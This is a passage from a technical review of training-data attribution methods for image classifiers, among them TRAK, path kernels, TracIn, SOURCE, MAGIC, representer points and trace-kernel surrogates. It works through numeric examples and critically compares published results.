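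A second removal test used CLIP, a type of network trained to match photographs with captions. For each of 100 photograph-caption pairs, Park and colleagues removed the 400 training examples that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5 per cent of the training set, and retrained ten times. They then measured the fall in similarity between the photograph and its caption, as a fraction of the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all such similarities. The similarity fell by 0.36 after removing TRAK's choices and by 0.11 after removing the 400 examples that CLIP placed closest to the pair. Removing TracIn's choices had no significant effect. In one case, the closest example, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. The examples that CLIP places closest to a pair are therefore not necessarily the ones that led it to associate the photograph with the caption.

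TRAK can also replace datamodels in ModelDiff. In the Living17 comparison, it again picked out spider webs, with a hundredth of the computation.

### Number of networks and projection size

TRAK's accuracy depends heavily on the number of networks. On CIFAR-2, the LDS was 0.096 with one network and about 0.5 with 100. Checkpoints from the same training run can replace some of the separate networks. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints gave an LDS of 0.355 when each came from a different run and 0.329 when they came from only five runs. Five runs therefore work nearly as well as 100, although TRAK still has to compute and compress the gradients at all 100 checkpoints.

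Park and colleagues found that the LDS rose with the projection size k and then fell, even though a larger k preserves inner products more accurately. They suspected that a small projection acts as regularisation, which TRAK otherwise lacks. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, tested this by adding a damping constant λ to the matrix before inverting it, as in influence functions. On MNIST and CIFAR-2, a projection size of 8,192 gave poor results when λ was small, but larger projections gave the best results once λ was tuned. For text-to-image models, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) likewise reports that TRAK's LDS depends strongly on λ and hardly differs between projection sizes of 4,096 and 32,768.

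*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains why k and λ interact. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma concerns distances and inner products, but TRAK also inverts a matrix built from the compressed gradients. Inversion magnifies the directions in which gradients vary least, so small errors there can become large. Without damping, projection preserves every score exactly only if k is at least the rank of the uncompressed matrix, which in a large network is usually close to the number of training images. TRAK's k is well below this, at 20,000 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 15,000 for ImageNet's 1.28 million. The scores can still be good on average, but not every score is guaranteed to be accurate.

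With damping, k needs to grow only in proportion to the effective dimension, the sum of e/(e + λ) over the matrix's eigenvalues e. If the eigenvalues are 10, 1 and 0.01 and λ is 0.1, the rank is 3 but the effective dimension is about 2, because the smallest eigenvalue adds only about 0.09. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-2 with 5,000 training images, a k of 10 to 100 times the effective dimension was enough. A very large λ makes the projection error tiny but also removes the useful effect of the inverse matrix, so Hu and colleagues advise choosing λ by its LDS on a validation set before increasing k.

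Tuning λ by the LDS requires hundreds of retrained networks, which defeats the purpose of a cheap method. Wang and colleagues therefore derived a substitute that needs only the existing network. For a query with gradient g, let F be the average of ∇L∇Lᵀ over the training images, and let

t_j = gᵀ (F + λI)^(−j) F g

They choose the λ at which t₂/√(t₁t₃), averaged over a set of queries, is closest to 0.5. This ratio lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 as λ grows. The theory behind this method gives a condition under which raising λ still improves the LDS, but the cut-off of 0.5 is a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments. The λ chosen this way clearly improved on no damping and often came close to the best λ, for both TRAK and influence functions.

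*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error from each of TRAK's approximations. The Newton step adds almost no error. Linearising the network can produce an error as large as the effect being estimated, although it mostly keeps strong effects distinct from weak ones. In a three-class simulation, the linearised effects of training examples on themselves were typically 1.6 to 1.8 times too large. TRAK scores can therefore identify influential images, but they don't reliably measure how much change removing those images would cause.

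Projection makes TRAK's ranking of training images less accurate. When a model's d weights are projected down to k dimensions, the score of an image for an identical query shrinks in proportion to k/d, but scores between unrelated images shrink only in proportion to √(k/d). Reducing k to a quarter of d therefore halves the ratio of the first score to the second. Tong and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier of 1,800 weights, comparing TRAK's top-ranked image with the true one for 100 queries. The two matched for 75 queries without projection, and for 68, 44 and 26 when k was 75, 50 and 25 per cent of d.

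For the ResNet-18 on ImageNet, k is only about 0.14 per cent of the number of weights, but TRAK's LDS is clearly above zero. The main proofs by Tong and colleagues cover models with fewer weights than training images. In a larger network, the training gradients span at most as many dimensions as there are images, so the projection probably loses less information than the ratio of k to the number of weights suggests.

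### Attribution without access to the network

TRAK needs the network's gradients, which companies that sell access to a model rarely provide. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, examine what an outsider can do without the trained weights. They assume that the outsider has the training set, which is often not true of commercial models, and consider five situations:

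- The outsider knows the type of architecture and can query the model, but doesn't know details such as the number of layers.
- The outsider knows only the type of architecture.
- The outsider can only query the model.
- The outsider knows nothing about the model and cannot query it.
- The outsider knows the full design but cannot afford to train a network.

In the first four situations, the outsider trains a substitute network on the same data and computes attribution scores from its gradients. An outsider who can query the original network can also train the substitute to copy its outputs. Zhang and colleagues found that a substitute of the same type as the original, such as another ResNet, approximated the scores well even if its size differed. Substitutes of a different, randomly chosen type failed, even when trained on the original's outputs. Apparently, two networks can give similar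 answers while depending on their training images in different ways.

For the fifth situation, Park and colleagues computed scores from networks that had not been trained on the dataset at all, and these were still informative. Some of what TRAK measures therefore comes from the architecture and the images alone. Such scores could help someone choose training data before training a model. Scores did improve with training, which is consistent with the case for the after kernel.

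Zhang and colleagues also point out that the LDS cannot evaluate attribution for one set of trained weights, because it compares scores with the outputs of newly trained networks. A substitute could therefore score well on the LDS and still be wrong about the network a company sells.

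## Writing a trained network as a sum over its training path

TRAK uses gradients from the end of training, so it misses most of the training images' earlier effects on the network. In 2020, Domingos took all of training into account and showed that the output of a network trained by gradient descent can be written as its output before training plus one term for each training image. He concluded that every such network is approximately a kernel machine.

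### Deriving the path kernel

The sum follows from the chain rule. Suppose that the learning rate is so small that the weights move along a smooth curve, and let ℓᵢ(t) be the slope of the loss with respect to the output on training image xᵢ at time t. Gradient descent on the whole training set moves the weights at the rate

dw/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t) ∇f(xᵢ)

The output on a query x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dw/dt, which gives

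df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ)

where K_t is the eNTK at time t. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

f_end(x) = f_start(x) − Σᵢ ∫ ℓᵢ(t) K_t(x, xᵢ) dt

The path kernel is the eNTK integrated over the same curve, K_path(x, xᵢ) = ∫ K_t(x, xᵢ) dt. Domingos multiplies and divides each term by it, which produces the form of a kernel machine:

f_end(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K_path(x, xᵢ) + b

Here b is the output before training. The coefficient aᵢ is the average of −ℓᵢ over training, with each moment weighted by K_t(x, xᵢ).

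A model with a single weight, f(x) = wx, illustrates the arithmetic. The weight starts at 0, the loss is ½(f(x) − y)², and the learning rate is 0.1. The training points are P₁, with input 1 and target 1, and P₂, with input 2 and target 0. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is the error f(x) − y, and the eNTK of two inputs is their product. At each step, each training point therefore adds −0.1 × error × input × 3 to the output for the query x = 3.

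| Step | w before the step | Error on P₁ | Error on P₂ | Added by P₁ | Added by P₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.2 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | | 0.57 | −0.12 |

After two steps w is 0.15, so f(3) = 0.45. P₁ contributes 0.57 and P₂ contributes −0.12. P₂ contributes nothing in step 1 because a weight of zero already fits it, and its contribution in step 2 is negative because P₁ has raised the weight. The path kernel with the query, summed over the two steps, is 0.6 for P₁ and 1.2 for P₂. Dividing each contribution by its kernel value gives coefficients of 0.95 and −0.1.

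### Coefficients that depend on the query

In this model, the coefficients 0.95 and −0.1 are the same for every query because the kernel stays constant during training. In a neural network, the eNTK changes during training, so the coefficients differ between queries.

Suppose that −ℓᵢ for some training image is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second. The eNTK between this image and one query is 1 in the first half and 3 in the second, while for another query it is 3 and then 1. Counting each half as one unit of time, the path kernel is 4 for both queries, but the image's terms in the sum are 1.6 and 3.2, so its coefficients are 0.4 and 0.8. If the eNTK instead goes from 1 to −1, the path kernel is zero but the term is 0.8, so no coefficient multiplied by the path kernel can give the term.

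The main objection to calling the network a kernel machine is that its coefficients depend on the query. An ordinary kernel machine fixes its coefficients during training, and the query enters only through the kernel. If the coefficients may vary freely with the query, almost any function fits the formula, and theorems about kernel machines no longer apply. Domingos acknowledges in a remark that aᵢ and b depend on the query, but argues that the coefficients still play a similar role to the example weights in a support vector machine. The objection does not affect the sum, because the chain rule gives each term without coefficients.

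Domingos also offers a version that moves the loss slope into the kernel, so that every coefficient is −1. But the resulting function uses the training image's label and loss, not the query's, so it isn't symmetric and therefore isn't a kernel.

In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) avoid the division by keeping the loss slope inside the integral, and accept coefficients that depend on both the training data and the query. They extend the formula from smooth gradient descent to training with random batches, momentum and the optimiser Adam, which rescales the step for each weight. The extended formula describes the network's expected output over random batches, with an error proportional to the learning rate. The theory assumes smooth networks, which excludes those with the ReLU activation function, such as ResNet and Inception.

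### An exact sum for finite steps

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove the assumption of a tiny learning rate. A real training step computes the training images' gradients once and then moves the weights in a straight line. The query's gradient changes along that line, so they average it. If ḡ_s(x) is the average during step s, the change in the output is exactly

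−ε Σᵢ ℓᵢ,ₛ ḡ_s(x) · ∇f_s(xᵢ)

where the training gradients ∇f_s(xᵢ) and the slopes ℓᵢ,ₛ come from the start of the step. Within one step the coefficients −εℓᵢ,ₛ no longer depend on the query. They do change from step to step, so a network trained for 1,000 steps is a sum of 1,000 kernel machines.

To write the trained network as a single kernel machine, Bell and colleagues need coefficients that stay constant throughout training. They therefore treat the logarithm of the softmax as part of the network, so that its outputs are log-probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is then minus the output for the correct label, so its derivative is always −1 with respect to that output and 0 with respect to the others. The network must also start with the same output for every image, so they initialize the last layer's weights to zero. The kernel has to treat training images and query images differently,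 because only the query's gradient is averaged.

Using log-probabilities as outputs answers the formal objection, but the coefficients then no longer show which images matter. With logits as outputs, an image that the network already classifies confidently has a small loss slope. With log-probabilities, the slope is always −1 and the gradient shrinks instead, so all the differences between training images are in the kernel. The reduction to one kernel machine also fails for squared error, because its slope changes during training.

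Bell and colleagues first tested the formula on an artificial dataset with three classes of 1,000 points each, in 100 dimensions. They trained a network with one hidden layer and approximated each average with 100 points along the step. The sum reproduced the network's outputs to within the computer's rounding error. The kernel values did not follow the distance between points, and some training points close to a class boundary had slightly more weight than others in their class. The kernel also gave high values and confident predictions far from any training data, where a hand-picked kernel would normally give low values.

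They then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, saving the weights after every step. The sum matched the network's predictions closely with 200 points per step, but poorly with one, the number used in earlier approximations of the path kernel. So treating real training steps as a smooth curve can cause large errors even on handwritten digits. The exact method needs every intermediate set of weights and a gradient for every training image at each set, which would take a lot of computation for a ResNet on ImageNet.

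### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced TracIn, a similar sum that takes less compute. TracIn tracks the loss on the query q instead of the output. A training step on image z with learning rate ε lowers that loss by about ε ∇L(q) · ∇L(z), and TracIn attributes the reduction to z. Hammoudeh and Lowd explain that if every batch contains a single image and the optimiser is plain gradient descent, the exact reductions add up to the total fall in the query's loss.

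Real batches contain many images, and following every step is expensive. The practical version therefore uses a few saved checkpoints:

score of z for q = Σ_c ε_c ∇L(q, w_c) · ∇L(z, w_c)

For a network with one output, each loss gradient is a loss slope multiplied by an output gradient, so every term in TracIn is an eNTK value multiplied by two loss slopes. TracIn is therefore the path sum sampled at a few points. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that TracIn's formula assumes the network sees each training example once between checkpoints. It also cites evidence that TracIn overestimates the influence of outliers, which have unusually large gradients.

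*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In the one-weight model, suppose we saved only the final weight of 0.15 and used it for both steps. P₁ would get 0.51, and P₂ would get −0.36, which is three times P₂'s true term. The total would be 0.15 instead of 0.45.

### Why a term is not the effect of removal

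Even an exact sum doesn't show how the output would change if a training example were removed. If we retrain the one-weight model for two steps without P₁, the weight stays at zero and f(3) = 0. Removing P₁ therefore lowers the output by 0.45, although its term is 0.57. The two numbers differ because subtracting P₁'s term from the sum leaves P₂'s term at −0.12, while retraining without P₁ makes it zero. P₂ lowered the weight only because P₁ had raised it.

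Removing P₂ does change the output by exactly its term, from 0.45 to 0.57, because P₂ acted only in the last step and its removal changes no other step. In general, the earlier an image has its effect, the more steps remain in which other images can cancel or reinforce it.

The difference can grow without limit. If training continues, the weight settles at 0.2 and f(3) at 0.6. The errors on P₁ and P₂ are then −0.8 and 0.4, and their gradients cancel. But each further step adds 0.24 to P₁'s term and subtracts 0.24 from P₂'s. After 1,000 steps, the terms have moved by 240 in opposite directions, although the model has not changed. By comparison, training to convergence without P₁ lowers f(3) by only 0.6, and training without P₂ raises it by only 2.4. A network that fits every training image perfectly avoids this growth because its loss slopes shrink to zero, but the order in which it learned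 still affects the terms.

More than one exact decomposition is possible. Bell and colleagues point out that the straight line between two successive sets of weights is only one possible route. Changing the weights one at a time would also give an exact sum, with the same total but generally different terms for the individual images.

The terms are still useful as a history of one training run. They show which images pushed an output up or down, and when. They don't show what the network would have output without a given image, because that also depends on how removing the image would have changed every later training step.

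### Unrolling and SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation, from which Mlodozeniec and colleagues derived the influence function, estimates that response. It tracks the shift in the network's weights that results from giving image z slightly more weight in training. Each step that uses z adds a push, −ε∇L(z) multiplied by z's share of the batch. Every later step, whether or not it uses z, multiplies the existing shift by

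I − εH

where I leaves the shift unchanged and H is the Hessian of that step's loss. Where the loss curves steeply, later training quickly erases the shift. Where it is flat, the shift persists. At the end, the inner product of the shift with the query's gradient gives the estimated effect.

In the one-weight model, H is 1² + 2² = 5, so each step halves any earlier shift. P₁ raises the weight by 0.1 in step 1, and 0.05 of that remains after step 2. P₁ adds another 0.09 in step 2, so its total effect on the weight is 0.14, which raises the model's output on the query by 0.42.

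| | P₁ | P₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Term in the path sum | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Unrolled estimate | 0.42 | −0.12 |
| Output with the point minus output without it | 0.45 | −0.12 |

The remaining error of 0.03 comes from extrapolating a small change in P₁'s weight to its full removal, as in an influence function.

Exact unrolling used to require storing every intermediate set of weights, and by 2024 the largest network that anyone had unrolled this way had 300,000 weights. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, which needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments, three in most of the experiments, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. Consider a direction with curvature σ in a segment of K steps. A shift from earlier segments shrinks by the factor e^(−εKσ), and the segment multiplies z's average gradient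 by

(1 − e^(−εKσ)) / σ

With ε = 0.1 and K = 100, this multiplier is about 1 for a curvature of 1, the same as in an influence function. For a curvature of 0.001, it is about 10, while an undamped influence function would use 1,000. In flat directions, SOURCE adds up the pushes much as TracIn does, because training ends before the curvature has much effect. This resembles damping with λ = 1/(εK), so the length of training sets a constant that people otherwise choose by trial and error. SOURCE uses EK-FAC to estimate the curvatures. With six checkpoints, it takes about six times the computation of an influence function.

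The researchers compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and similarity of last-layer activations. With a single training run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. When they averaged scores over ten networks, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on the first two datasets, but another method did better on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9. Also on CIFAR-10, removing the images that SOURCE ranked highest caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods.

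TracIn's results on Fashion-MNIST fit the argument about later steps. Its LDS was 0.20 with one network and 0.21 with ten, while TRAK's rose from 0.08 to 0.26. Averaging over networks removes noise, but it can't correct for TracIn's omission of how the other images respond.

SOURCE helped most when training stopped early or had several stages. The researchers gave 30 per cent of the Fashion-MNIST images random labels and trained for only three epochs. Influence functions, which assume that training has converged, did worse than TracIn, and SOURCE did best. The researchers also trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and asked which first-stage images still mattered. SOURCE can treat the stages as separate segments, but the researchers had to merge them into one dataset for influence functions and TRAK. SOURCE again performed well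 against both methods.

### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) unrolls every training step without approximating the Hessian. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights and goes back through training one step at a time. At each step, it calculates how much the weight given to each image in the batch affects the query's loss, then passes the gradient back to the previous step. Adding up each image's contributions gives the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to that image's weight, known as a metagradient. To save memory, the algorithm stores only a few intermediate states and recomputes the rest when it needs them.

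*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that a single metagradient predicts the query's loss for any subset of the training set, because the derivative doesn't depend on which images are removed.

Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the starting weights and the order of the batches, so that two runs differed only in their training data. This removes training noise and makes it meaningful to ask what one particular network would have done with different data. They trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, removed random sets of 1 per cent of the images, and compared predicted with actual losses on 50 test images. MAGIC's average LDS was 0.96, against about 0.25 for the best existing methods. Its predictions were also the right size, whereas those of TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude.

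These numbers are not comparable with the LDS of 0.413 that Park and colleagues reported for TRAK, because that test removed half the images and averaged over several noisy runs. The fixed-seed test also puts TRAK and EK-FAC at a disadvantage, because researchers normally use them to predict average behaviour over many runs. Still, the LDS of 0.96 shows that a linear estimate can be almost perfect for small removals if it follows training exactly. MAGIC's accuracy fell when Ilyas and Engstrom removed up to 20 per cent of the images, as expected of an extrapolation.

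MAGIC takes about 15 minutes to answer one query on CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor, three to five times as long as training the network. Running it on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take more than 100 days. TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times longer than MAGIC for a single query, but additional queries add little time.

MAGIC also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, and under many standard recipes it doesn't. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), which developed the underlying algorithm, describes modifying the recipe to make it "metasmooth". A simpler fix is to train for a few hundred steps first and start the attribution from there, but the scores then exclude what the network learned in those steps. The ResNet-9 trained for only 600 steps, so for such a network this fix could leave out much of the training.

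### Errors in methods that follow training

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the errors in such estimates. To get a reference value, they omitted an image from one training step, repeated all the later steps unchanged, and recorded the change in loss on another image. This is narrower than a full leave-one-out effect. They divided the error into three parts: any mismatch between the formula and the real training procedure, any inaccuracy in the linear approximation, and small rounding differences.

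The most important mismatch is that most existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, while developers often train with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW stores information about earlier gradients and uses it to scale later steps, so omitting an image changes this stored information as well as the weights. Deng and colleagues derived a formula, AdamW-influence, that accounts for both changes. The table gives the rank correlation with the reference value for networks trained on MNIST with AdamW.

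| Network | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected | 0.0001 | 0.242 | 0.294 |
| Fully connected | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional | 0.0001 | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| Convolutional | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |

The corrected formula is better in every row, but the learning rate matters even more. At a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation for the convolutional network is close to zero with either formula. Most of the remaining error comes from the linear approximation, which is less accurate for larger steps, and this error accumulates over later steps. Estimates for images used near the end of training are almost perfect at all three learning rates.

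Deng and colleagues suggest two remedies besides matching the optimiser. One is a formula that estimates the size of the error for each image without retraining. On MNIST, its estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. The other, for people who use attribution to choose training images, is to predict each image's effect only a few training steps ahead. For the fully connected network, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 steps at 0.001 and 25 steps at 0.0001.

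Their low correlations seem to conflict with MAGIC's 0.96, but they did not test MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom ensured that training was smooth, calculated exact derivatives, and removed 500 images at a time from all of training. Any of these could explain part of the difference. The error analysis for image classifiers also uses only MNIST.

### Recording gradients during training

Training already computes the gradients that attribution needs, then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautiyal, 2026) compresses and stores each example's gradient during training, along with the statistics for a K-FAC approximation of the curvature. A later query then needs no further pass through the training set. TracIn has to store or recompute such gradients and does not correct for curvature.

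Most of the evidence concerns language models. The one image result comes from CIFAR-2, where the LDS was 0.26 when only the last layer was trained. That was 15.7 times the LDS when all layers were trained, which implies that the full network scored less than 0.02. The full network used batch normalisation, which rescales each image's activations using the average and spread of the whole batch. Each image therefore affects the gradients of the others, and the method can't separate them. Nautiyal advises against using the per-image method on such networks, which include the standard ResNets. Freezing the earlier layers avoids the problem, but the scores then cover only the last layer, as in Koh and Liang's dog-versus-fish experiment.

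## A kernel model that imitates ResNet-18

An exact sum over the training path needs the weights from every training step, which people rarely keep, whereas a surrogate model needs only the finished network. The researcher uses a kernel taken from the network to fit a kernel machine to the same training images, then explains the kernel machine, whose output is a sum with one term per image. The explanation carries over to the network only if the two models behave alike. *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (Engel, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how closely the two models match for several kernels. Its main image example is a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

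### Representer points

An earlier surrogate, by Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, uses only the network's last layer. That layer computes the logit for class c as the inner product of the class's weights w_c and the features φ(x), which are the activations entering the layer. Suppose the training loss includes a penalty, λ times the sum of the layer's squared weights. Once training has converged, the penalty's gradient, 2λw_c, must cancel the average gradient of the loss. Solving for w_c gives

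w_c = Σᵢ α_ic φ(xᵢ), where α_ic = −ℓ_ic / (2λn)

and ℓ_ic is the slope of the loss on training image xᵢ with respect to logit c. The logit for a query x is therefore

logit_c(x) = Σᵢ α_ic φ(xᵢ) · φ(x)

With cross-entropy loss, α_ic is positive if xᵢ belongs to class c and negative if it doesn't. It is close to zero if the network classifies xᵢ confidently. Yeh and colleagues call images with positive terms excitatory and those with negative terms inhibitory.

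Many networks were trained without this penalty, or their training stopped before converging. For these, the method retrains the last layer with the penalty to reproduce the network's own probabilities. For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, retraining took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the old ones. Explaining a query then took about 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions.

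Yeh and colleagues used the method to study a ResNet-50 that had misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the most inhibitory training images included the same four photographs, which showed antelopes alongside other animals and had labels such as "zebra" or "elephant". The researchers conclude that training on such photographs led the network to suppress "antelope" when a small antelope appears with something larger. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by correcting the four labels and retraining, and it doesn't explain why the network predicted "deer" rather than one of the remaining classes.

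### The trace kernel

By the last layer, a network has discarded much of what distinguishes one picture of a dog from another. The eNTK includes the gradients of every layer, but its 10 × 10 tables for all pairs of CIFAR-10 training images would hold 250 billion numbers in total. Engel and colleagues reduce each table to a single number, the trace kernel. They keep only the table's diagonal, which compares gradients of the same logit, add up its ten entries and divide by the lengths of the gradients:

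K(x, x′) = Σ_c ∇f_c(x) · ∇f_c(x′) / (G(x) G(x′)), where G(x) = √(Σ_c ‖∇f_c(x)‖²)

Suppose a network has two logits and two weights. If the query's gradients for the two logits are (3, 0) and (0, 4) and a training image's are (4, 0) and (0, 3), the dot products sum to 12 + 12 = 24. Each image's combined gradient has length 5, so K is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Making the training image's gradients ten times longer would raise the sum to 240 but leave K at 0.96. Charpiat and colleagues use the same cosine normalisation.

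The surrogate is a linear model fitted to the kernel values:

logit_c(x) = Σᵢ W_ci K(x, xᵢ) + b_c

For each CIFAR-10 class, the kernel model has 50,000 weights, one per training image, and one constant. Engel and colleagues fit them by minimising the cross-entropy loss on the original training labels. For a query image x, training image xᵢ contributes W_ci K(x, xᵢ) + b_c/n to the logit for class c, where n is the number of training images. These contributions add up exactly to the kernel model's logit. Suppose there are three training images, with kernel values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, weights for "dog" of 2, 1 and −3, and a constant of 0.3. They contribute 1.9, 0.6 and −0.5, which add up to a logit of 2. The weights are the same for every query, so this is an ordinary kernel machine, unlike Domingos's version of the path kernel.

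Computing the trace kernel for the ResNet-18 took 389 hours on one graphics processor. Random projection, which TRAK also uses, cut this to 1.12 hours by compressing each gradient to 10,240 numbers. A variant called the projected pseudo kernel, which first adds the ten logits' gradients together, took 7.4 minutes.

### Agreement with the network

Researchers had often judged kernel surrogates by whether they reached the network's test accuracy, which is weak evidence that two models make the same predictions. Two models that are each right on 93 per cent of images could make all their mistakes on different images and so disagree on 14 per cent of the test set.

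Engel and colleagues instead compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct class of each test image. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of image pairs that the models rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, τ ranged from 0.70 for a MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 to 0.88 for a small network that distinguishes two kinds of clothing. For the ResNet-18 it was 0.776, so the models ranked about 89 per cent of pairs in the same order.

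The table compares six kernels for the ResNet-18. "Shared errors" is the number of test images that both models misclassify as the same wrong class, divided by the number that at least one of them misclassifies.

| Kernel | Accuracy minus the network's, in percentage points | Shared errors | Kendall's τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trace kernel | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.776 |
| Trace kernel without normalisation | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.658 |
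| Projected trace kernel | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.737 |
| Projected pseudo kernel | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.407 |
| Activations from many layers | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.768 |
| Last-layer features | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.630 |

All six surrogates come within about half a percentage point of the network's accuracy, but τ varies from 0.407 to 0.776. The last-layer kernel is slightly more accurate than the trace kernel but follows the network less closely. The kernel built from activations in many layers does about as well as the trace kernel and shares more of the network's errors. For this network, using many layers seems to matter more than using gradients. On a language task, the trace kernel clearly outperformed both activation kernels.

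Engel and colleagues point out that if two unrelated models are nearly always right on a two-class task, both give outputs close to 0 for one class and close to 1 for the other. The Pearson correlation is then almost 1 even if the models have nothing else in common, so the near-perfect correlation that Yeh and colleagues reported for VGG-16 is less impressive than it looks. In the same situation, τ would be 0.5. This baseline should be lower for the probability of the correct class, which mostly forms one cluster near 1, but two models trained on the same images will still tend to find the same photographs difficult. Comparing two separately trained ResNet-18s would show how much of the 0.776 comes from this tendency, but the published results don't include that comparison.

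The researchers fitted the surrogate to the original labels, using the network's gradients but not its outputs. When they fitted it to the network's outputs instead, τ for the trace kernel fell from 0.776 to 0.442. They suggest that the surrogate matches the network better when both solve the same training problem. This explanation is incomplete, because the same change raised τ for the pseudo kernel from 0.407 to 0.671.

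Agreement on ordinary photographs also doesn't guarantee agreement on other inputs. Engel and colleagues separately trained small networks to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and built support vector machines from the networks' tangent kernels. Small, deliberately chosen pixel changes caused far more errors in the support vector machines than in the networks. Individual explanations can fail even on ordinary photographs. The ResNet-18 correctly classified a photograph of a horse in front of a trailer, but the trace-kernel surrogate labelled it "truck", so the surrogate's terms explain a decision that the network didn't make.

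### Tracing a yellow square

Engel and colleagues tested the kernels on poisoned data, where the correct answer is known. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed their labels to "deer". A convolutional network trained on this set learned to label almost any picture with a yellow square as a deer. For each test image, with and without a square, the researchers then found the five most similar training images under each kernel. They flagged the test image if at least three of the five were poisoned.

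Precision is the share of flagged images that had a square, and recall is the share of images with a square that the method flagged. Both were at least 99.9 per cent for the trace kernel, its unnormalised version and the two projected kernels. The kernel built from many layers' activations was nearly as good. For the last-layer kernel, the paper reports a precision of 1.65 per cent and a recall of 50.61 per cent. These two numbers can't both be right if half of the test images had squares, as the paper describes. Flagging half of the images with squares and every image without one would still give a precision of about 34 per cent. The paper may have swapped the two values, but the kernel would still have failed, because it would have flagged very few images and been right about only half of them.

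This test uses only the kernels, not the fitted weights, so it answers the similarity question. It shows that the trace kernel is sensitive to a feature the network relies on. It is weaker evidence about the surrogate's terms, and on the images with squares the trace-kernel surrogate followed the network only moderately (τ = 0.569).

### Many images or a few?

Explanations based on training images usually show the few images with the highest scores. Engel and colleagues argue that this can mislead. They plotted the trace-kernel terms for a selection of test images and found none in which a few training images dominated. In each case, the average term for a class lay within the middle half of that class's terms, so a few extreme values did not determine it. For example, if 5,000 dog photographs add an average of 0.002 each to the "dog" logit, they add 10 in total, and a top-ranked photograph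 that adds 0.02 contributes only 0.2 per cent of that. They conclude that most of the training set drives the decision and that the top images need to be shown with the whole distribution.

They also caution that the pattern probably comes from the cosine normalisation. Without it, most terms fall in a much narrower range and the extreme ones stand out more. They saw the same difference between the normalised and unnormalised versions of every kernel they compared. There is a reason to normalise, since it raised τ from 0.658 to 0.776, but matching the network's outputs more closely doesn't show that the surrogate divides credit correctly.

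The method of fitting matters too. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, a method later renamed DualXDA, replace the last layer with a support vector machine that separates all the classes at once. Only training images that lie on or inside the margin between classes receive a non-zero weight λᵢⱼ, where j is a class that the image could be confused with. The term for logit c is

- (Σ_{j≠c} λᵢⱼ) φ(xᵢ) · φ(x) if xᵢ has label c
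- −λᵢ_c φ(xᵢ) · φ(x) if it has another label

A training image that the support vector machine classifies correctly and beyond the margin has a term of exactly zero for every query. The setting that controls how strictly the machine enforces the margin also controls how many images have non-zero terms. Representer points and DualView use the same features, but only DualView is designed to leave most images out. The number of images in an explanation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of surrogate. Engel and colleagues suggest that a nearest-neighbour surrogate might give a sparse explanation.

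Yolcu and colleagues tested DualView on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They checked whether the top-ranked training image belongs to the predicted class, whether it belongs to the right subclass when the network was trained only on broader groups, whether wrong labels rank highly, and whether the method finds training images with an artificial mark that misled the network. They report results comparable to those of other methods with considerably less computation. None of these tests involved removing the top-ranked images and retraining, so they can't establish whether the few images DualView selects are the ones that matter.

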